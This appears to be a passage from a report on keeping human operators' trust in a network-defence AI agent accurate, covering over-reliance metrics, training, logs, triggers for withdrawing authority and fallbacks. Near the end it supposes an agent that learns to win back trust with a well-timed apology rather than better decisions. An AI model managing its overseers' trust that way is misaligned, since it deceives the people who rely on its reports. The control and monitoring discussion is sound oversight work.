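Operators A and B each saw 30 wrong recommendations, enough for a rough estimate of over-reliance. If the agent were right 98% of the time, 200 recommendations would include only about four wrong ones. An operator who rejected all four would have a measured over-reliance rate of zero, but the true rate could be as high as 53% (the upper 95% limit). To measure the rate to within about 10 percentage points, the depot would need nearly 100 wrong recommendations, which would take about 5,000 recommendations in all.

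Evaluators can plant wrong recommendations to collect enough errors sooner, but an operator who sees an error in every seventh recommendation will probably check more carefully than one who sees an error in every fiftieth. A better plan is to plant two a week in ordinary work for a year, with software that prevents the agent from carrying them out. Operators should know that errors are being planted, but not when. This will still make errors somewhat more common, so the results may slightly overstate how often operators catch them.

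### Incidents with no known right answer

After a real incident, reviewers may never find out whether a recommendation was right. As in shadow running, they should check a random sample of the machines that the agent and the analyst both left alone. Otherwise, the error count will leave out intrusions that both missed.

They should also report over-reliance as a range. Suppose they identify 25 wrong recommendations, five of which the analyst accepted, and can't tell whether another ten that the analyst accepted were right. Over-reliance is then between 20% (5 of 25), if all ten were right, and 43% (15 of 35), if all ten were wrong.

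Even when reviewers know the outcome, they should judge the recommendation first on what the analyst and the agent could have known at the time. Guo and colleagues add that a mistake matters less when the two options looked almost equally good, so just counting errors can exaggerate the harm from close decisions.

### One bad action behind a good average

The agent's 170 right recommendations might break down like this:

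| Action | Recommendations | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | 160 | 152 (95%) | 8 |
| Restore a server | 40 | 18 (45%) | 22 |
| Total | 200 | 170 (85%) | 30 |

An operator who believes the agent is right 85% of the time is correct on average but overestimates the accuracy of its restorations by 40 percentage points. Neither a question about the agent as a whole nor a single over-reliance rate would reveal this error. If all six wrong recommendations that B accepted were restorations, B's over-reliance rate for restorations would be 27% instead of 20%, and six servers would have lost recent work.

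The depot should therefore ask about each kind of action separately and calculate separate rates. Splitting the data leaves fewer errors in each group, with only eight wrong blocks in this example. A small sample is acceptable for blocks because they expire by themselves, so evaluators should use most of their planted errors to test how operators respond to bad advice about restoring servers.

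## Train operators and keep trust accurate in service

Over-reliance rates show which of the agent's mistakes an operator tends to accept. Before the agent goes into service, training has to make those mistakes easier for operators to catch. Once it is in service, the unit has to keep operators' beliefs up to date, because the agent, the network and the attackers will all change.

### A training sequence

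The depot could train its analysts in four steps:

| Step | What the analyst does | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the limits | Studies the agent's record for each kind of action, and what its training left out | Can estimate the success rates a month later |
| Practise with its failures | Handles recorded incidents that the agent got wrong | Rejects more wrong recommendations without rejecting many more right ones |
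| Exercise together | Works through a whole incident with the agent, the dispatch office and a red team | The team defends better than the analyst or the agent alone |
| Work without it | Contains an attack with the agent switched off | The time taken stays within an agreed limit |

Analysts should train on the agent's own failures, collected during shadow running and red-team attacks. Invented errors may teach them to look for mistakes that this agent never makes. An RL agent's errors tend to cluster in unfamiliar situations, so analysts should also learn to recognise those situations, such as the first week after a new contractor connects to the network.

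General courses on AI are a weaker substitute. Military Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) reports that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wants US Air Force officers to take "just-in-time" courses that add up to certificates. RAND found a lack of assessments of such certificates in military organisations, so it advises piloting them first. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which is another reason to test these courses.

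### Practice with each kind of failure

Letting trainees experience an aid's failures is much more effective than telling them it can fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students first learned to manage faults by hand, and the researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the others.

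In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice in time. One real miss had apparently taught the first group about as much as training had taught the second, but at the depot such a miss could lead to the loss of a server.

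The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while the others had checked 49%. A 2006 experiment from the same research group had found the reverse pattern. Students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

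Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the two experiments together give good reason to practise each kind of failure separately. Operators of the depot's agent would practise at least a missed intruder, a needless isolation and a poor response to a real attack. The poor response may be the hardest to train for, because a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong.

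*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because practice greatly reduced one kind of error but did not remove it. Even a well-trained analyst therefore needs an agent with hourly caps and forbidden actions.

### Learning to work together

Joint exercises teach analysts when to consult the agent and when to leave it alone. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (March 2026) examines whether people can learn such teamwork skills efficiently. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, a related study by Lange, Zhang and colleagues, compared two ways of practising an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. People who received early guidance on how to use the AI's help worked with it much more robustly than those who practised at their own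 pace.

In two pilot studies reported in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) found that guidance improved teamwork but not task results. An instructor who judges a course by how fluently analysts consult the agent could therefore miss that they defend the network no better than before. Exercises should score the defence as well as the teamwork.

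A unit can compare training courses directly. *The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021) describes an experiment in which 30 teams of three, each including a person who played the agent, received coordination, trust or control training and then carried out missions in degraded conditions. The depot has too few analysts for an experiment of that size, but an army could run one across several sites.

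### Drills without the agent

Analysts who rarely contain an attack themselves may struggle to do so when the agent fails. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave engineering students one of three aids for the life-support task. One only diagnosed faults, one also recommended actions, and one carried out the repair once the student confirmed the plan. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. Only students with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control.

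A 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues discuss, found the opposite. It tested an aid that acted unless the operator vetoed it. When the aid broke down completely, its users coped better than people whose aid had only made recommendations, seemingly because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that diagnosing problems preserves more skill than entering commands does. The depot's analysts should therefore investigate some alerts themselves every week, in addition to full drills.

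The volunteers in these studies were new to the task, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly an experienced analyst's skill fades. The depot can use its own drill results to decide how often to hold drills. If containing the same kind of attack takes 12 minutes in January and 20 in April, a drill every three months is not enough.

### Drone wingmen and the "agent manual"

The US Air Force now has to settle many of these questions for its collaborative combat aircraft, semi-autonomous jets that fly with crewed fighters. It wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 a fighter pilot gave one of these jets broad tactical instructions, and its software worked out how to carry them out. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* adds that the Air Force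 did not disclose the manoeuvres or details of the software. The flight is evidence that a pilot can direct such an aircraft, but not of how reliably it carries out instructions.

A test pilot who has supervised these aircraft argued in War on the Rocks in 2026 that operators need an "agent manual". Pilots learn to treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction, but when an agent does something surprising, it may have found a good solution that nobody anticipated. The test pilot reviewed the three volumes of operating manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for the aircraft, and says no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

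The proposed manual would cover every aircraft that uses the same control software. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may differ from how hard they are for a person. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of a different shape. The manual would also express risk as a probability and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

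A small calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 actions are wrong, and a newly trained analyst is surprised by 30 of those and by 38 of the 950 correct ones. Stopping every surprising action would block more correct actions than wrong ones. But 44% of the surprising actions are wrong, compared with 5% of all actions, so surprise is a good reason to check. If the analyst gets to know the agent better and is surprised by the same 30 wrong actions but only 10 correct ones, 75% of the surprising actions are wrong.

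Checking takes time, as the proposal's own example shows. On the first live flight with this software, the agent had to stay inside a set area. When it made an inappropriate turn, the test pilot ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. This was sensible, and the pilot could do it without deciding whether the agent was clever or faulty. A manual for the depot could likewise let a surprising but reversible action continue while the analyst investigates, but stop a surprising restoration until someone approves it.

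Senior figures disagree about how quickly to adopt AI. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls for moving urgently from experiments to use across the service. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey favours narrow uses at first, so that operators still have a good idea of what the right answer should look like. Cropsey's approach fits the evidence better, because operators need to recognise wrong answers to learn when to trust the agent.

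Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall worries that the service will use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat. Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) reports that he wants pilots to gain experience mainly in simulators because they can complete many more trials there. Kendall also recalls a flight in an AI-modified F-16, after which engineers ran a million simulations overnight and flew the aircraft again the next day with adjusted software. Such rapid updates can improve an aircraft, but a pilot's experience with one version of the software may not apply to the next.

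### Whether operators are like dog handlers

The test pilot compares supervising an agent to handling a dog. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the same comparison into a model of training and responsibility. A military dog's handler can't see into its mind but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. The handler is also responsible for what the dog does, because the handler decides when to let it off the leash. Wood wants the operators of opaque AI systems to accept the same responsibility. An officer may order an operator to use a system, but the operator must refuse if using it in that situation would be unlawful.

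In return, handlers would be involved throughout the system's life. They would watch its training, try to trick or break it, help technicians investigate failures and have a say in any retraining. These are good recommendations for the depot even if the comparison between agents and dogs is wrong. Analysts who have spent a week trying to fool the agent should have a much better idea of when an intruder could fool it.

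Wood recognises several limits to the analogy. A fault in networked software can affect many machines at once, and a single mistake more often points to a wider problem, such as training data that an attacker has poisoned. Operators may also become too attached to their machines, as when one bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood adds that handlers also need some technical knowledge, because familiarity alone does not make a machine's behaviour predictable.

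A dog keeps its character from one day to the next, but engineers can replace an agent's policy overnight, which would leave a handler with instincts about an agent that no longer exists. A dog also usually works with one handler, while the depot's agent serves several shifts, and most of the analysts will have had no part in training it.

It would be unfair to blame a night-shift analyst for a penalty that engineers set badly or a permission that a commander forgot to withdraw. The analyst should answer for decisions made on the shift with the information and time available, the engineers for the agent's design and testing, and the commander for what the agent is authorized to do. Wood's model makes it harder to blame the software, but it could also make the most junior person responsible for everyone else's mistakes.

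The handler model is also only one of several. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *TG of the Month* notes that some researchers expect AI teammates to need the same skills as human ones, while others regard AI as a tool rather than a teammate. Nobody has shown that teaching operators any of these metaphors helps them rely on AI more accurately.

### What to do after a failure

Suppose the agent isolates the depot's file server in the middle of a legitimate backup. The analyst reconnects the server and sets server isolations to require approval, which takes seconds and prevents a repeat. The depot then has time to deal with the failure properly:

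1. **Establish the cause.** Engineers replay the logged observations and find that someone had moved the backup to a new time, but the agent still had the old schedule.
2. **Tell the operators.** Every shift learns what happened, why, and which other actions the fault could affect.
3. **Match the restriction to the cause.** Any action that relies on the backup schedule now needs approval, while blocks on connections to known malicious addresses continue as before.
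4. **Retest.** Engineers correct the schedule feed, then test the agent on the original incident and on variations of it, including a real intrusion during a backup.
5. **Restore authority gradually.** The agent goes back to announcing server isolations with a veto window, and someone reviews the first few.

Without the second step, operators will supply their own explanation, which may well be wrong. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. The 26 players had five aircraft to divide between attack and defence over seven minutes. One RL agent advised them on attack and another on defence, and they saw a score only at the end.

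The score depended mainly on when players sent aircraft to defend. Sending them late and a few at a time worked best, but the defensive adviser recommended sending them immediately and all together. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attacks instead, in effect correcting the wrong adviser's advice, and this made much less difference. Parakh and Feigh attribute this mistake to the delay between decisions and their results, which made it hard to work out which decision had caused the loss.

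The researchers inferred blame from changes in players' behaviour, but some players may have delayed their attacks for another reason, such as general caution. The sample was also small. But network defence also involves several agents, and consequences can appear hours later. If one agent lets an intruder in at midnight and another isolates the file server at two, staff will probably blame the second agent, although it may have saved the depot.

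### Repairing trust or needing less of it

Much research on trust after a failure concerns repair, or getting people to trust the machine again. Robots in these experiments apologise, explain, deny fault or promise to do better. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) reports that results are mixed and no method has proved superior. Apologies work better soon after the mistake, and explanations work less well when the mistake was severe. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites an experiment in which none of the four methods fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three failures.

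Webb and Hunt propose aiming for sufficient trust, meaning as much as the task requires. That amount can change even if nobody has made a mistake. Mapping an empty building with a slow robot requires little trust, while flying an unreliable drone near civilians requires a great deal. If trust is too low for the task, the team can build more trust, or give a person more control so that less trust is needed. If trust is too high, the team can lower it, for example by warning people that the task may exceed the robot's abilities.

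This is more useful to the depot than repair because the depot can do it even when engineers can't fix the fault yet. An analyst who approves each restoration needs much less trust in the agent than one who lets it restore servers alone, so a poor agent can remain useful while engineers work on it.

A weakness of the proposal is that operators can trust the agent enough to meet its requirement and still be mistaken. In Kalluri's simulation, the team with an unreliable robot had the highest trust of any scenario, 73.2, yet succeeded at only 33.4% of its tasks. The most productive team had the lowest trust, 38.2. The people were simulated, and the model reproduced the size of only four of eight known influences on trust, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. The depot should base the agent's authority on its measured performance and use operators' trust to decide which of them need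 more training.

Webb and Hunt also propose robots that continuously estimate how much each teammate trusts them and respond when trust falls. They have not yet tested the whole framework. One of its proposed signals, how closely people and robots synchronise their movements, has no equivalent for software on a network. A defensive agent that could detect falling trust might learn to restore it with a well-timed apology instead of better decisions.

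### When the network, the agent or the attacker changes

An agent can become less accurate on a new network even if its software hasn't changed. If the depot connects a second warehouse, the agent should return to shadow running there while keeping its authority on the original network. Analysts need to know where its authority ends, because a recommendation that is dependable on the original network may be untested in the new warehouse.

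Retraining changes the agent, so before a new version goes live, engineers can run the old and new policies on the same 500 recorded situations. Suppose the policies choose differently in 30 of them, and reviewers judge the new choice better in 22 and worse in 8. The new version is better overall, but analysts' experience with the old version would lead them to trust the new one too much in those 8 situations. Analysts should see all 30 before their next shift, and the screen should display the version number. Engineers should also keep the old version ready in case the new one performs badly.

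Attackers can change how operators treat the agent without touching its software. In the earlier example of a detector for rare attacks, an intruder who set off 200 more false alarms would reduce the share of alarms that are real from 8% to 3%. The detector would work as well as before, but analysts might ask someone to switch the agent off. Calibrating their trust carefully would not prevent this, because the intruder has changed the evidence they use to do it.

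The best defence is to treat a sudden run of false alarms as a possible attack. Analysts should group the alarms by source and pattern. If 190 of the 200 extra alarms come from one office printer, analysts can set those aside and judge the rest as usual while someone finds out who controls the printer. No single analyst should be able to disable the whole agent because its false alarms are frustrating. Reducing its authority for one kind of alert is usually enough.

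### Logs, triggers and a manual fallback

To investigate a failure, the depot needs a record of each decision that includes:

- the agent's version, its observations and its action probabilities
- the permissions, masks and priority settings in force at the time
- what the operator saw, how they responded and how long they took
- whether the action worked, and what reviewers later concluded about it

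The agent should not be able to alter these logs, and neither should anyone who has only the agent's password, since an intruder may have stolen it.

Reviewers can use the same records to decide when to withdraw the agent's authority. Suppose the agent blocks 100 connections a week and the depot accepts that 5% of the blocks will be needless. If the depot withdrew authority at five needless blocks in a week, it would do so in many normal weeks. With a limit of 11, chance alone would lead to withdrawal in only about one week in 87. If the true rate tripled to 15%, the depot would reach that limit in about 90% of weeks. If the rate rose only to 8%, detecting the change would take five or six weeks on average, so reviewers should also look at the monthly trend.

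Counting doesn't work for rare, drastic actions, which need triggers that respond to a single event:

| Trigger | Immediate change | Before authority returns |
|---|---|---|
| 11 needless blocks in a week | Blocks need approval | Reviewers find the cause and rule out a deliberate attack |
| One harmful server isolation | Server isolations need approval | The agent passes a retest on that incident and similar ones |
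| Missing or altered logs | The agent only recommends | Engineers verify the software and its records |
| Signs that an intruder controls the agent | Staff disconnect it | Engineers reinstall it and replace its passwords |

An intruder who knows these triggers could set one off on purpose, so each change has to leave the network with some defence. Having the agent ask for approval is often safer than switching it off, but not if it normally takes 150 actions an hour and the analyst can judge only 90. The fallback can't be for the analyst to do the same work by hand either, because the analyst couldn't keep up.

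The fallback has to be a simpler defence. The depot might slow all large file transfers, close its connection to contractors and switch on a short playbook that isolates any office laptop with known malware. The analyst would then deal only with the mission servers. This protects less and inconveniences more people, so the commander should agree in advance how long the depot can work that way.

The depot should test this fallback in an exercise by disconnecting the agent while an attack is under way, without warning the analyst. The test runs from the disconnection until the analyst has contained the intruder. The analyst has to find out what the agent had already changed, cancel its queued actions and log in with an account that still works. The exercise can expose problems before a real attack, such as a firewall password known only to someone who is on holiday.
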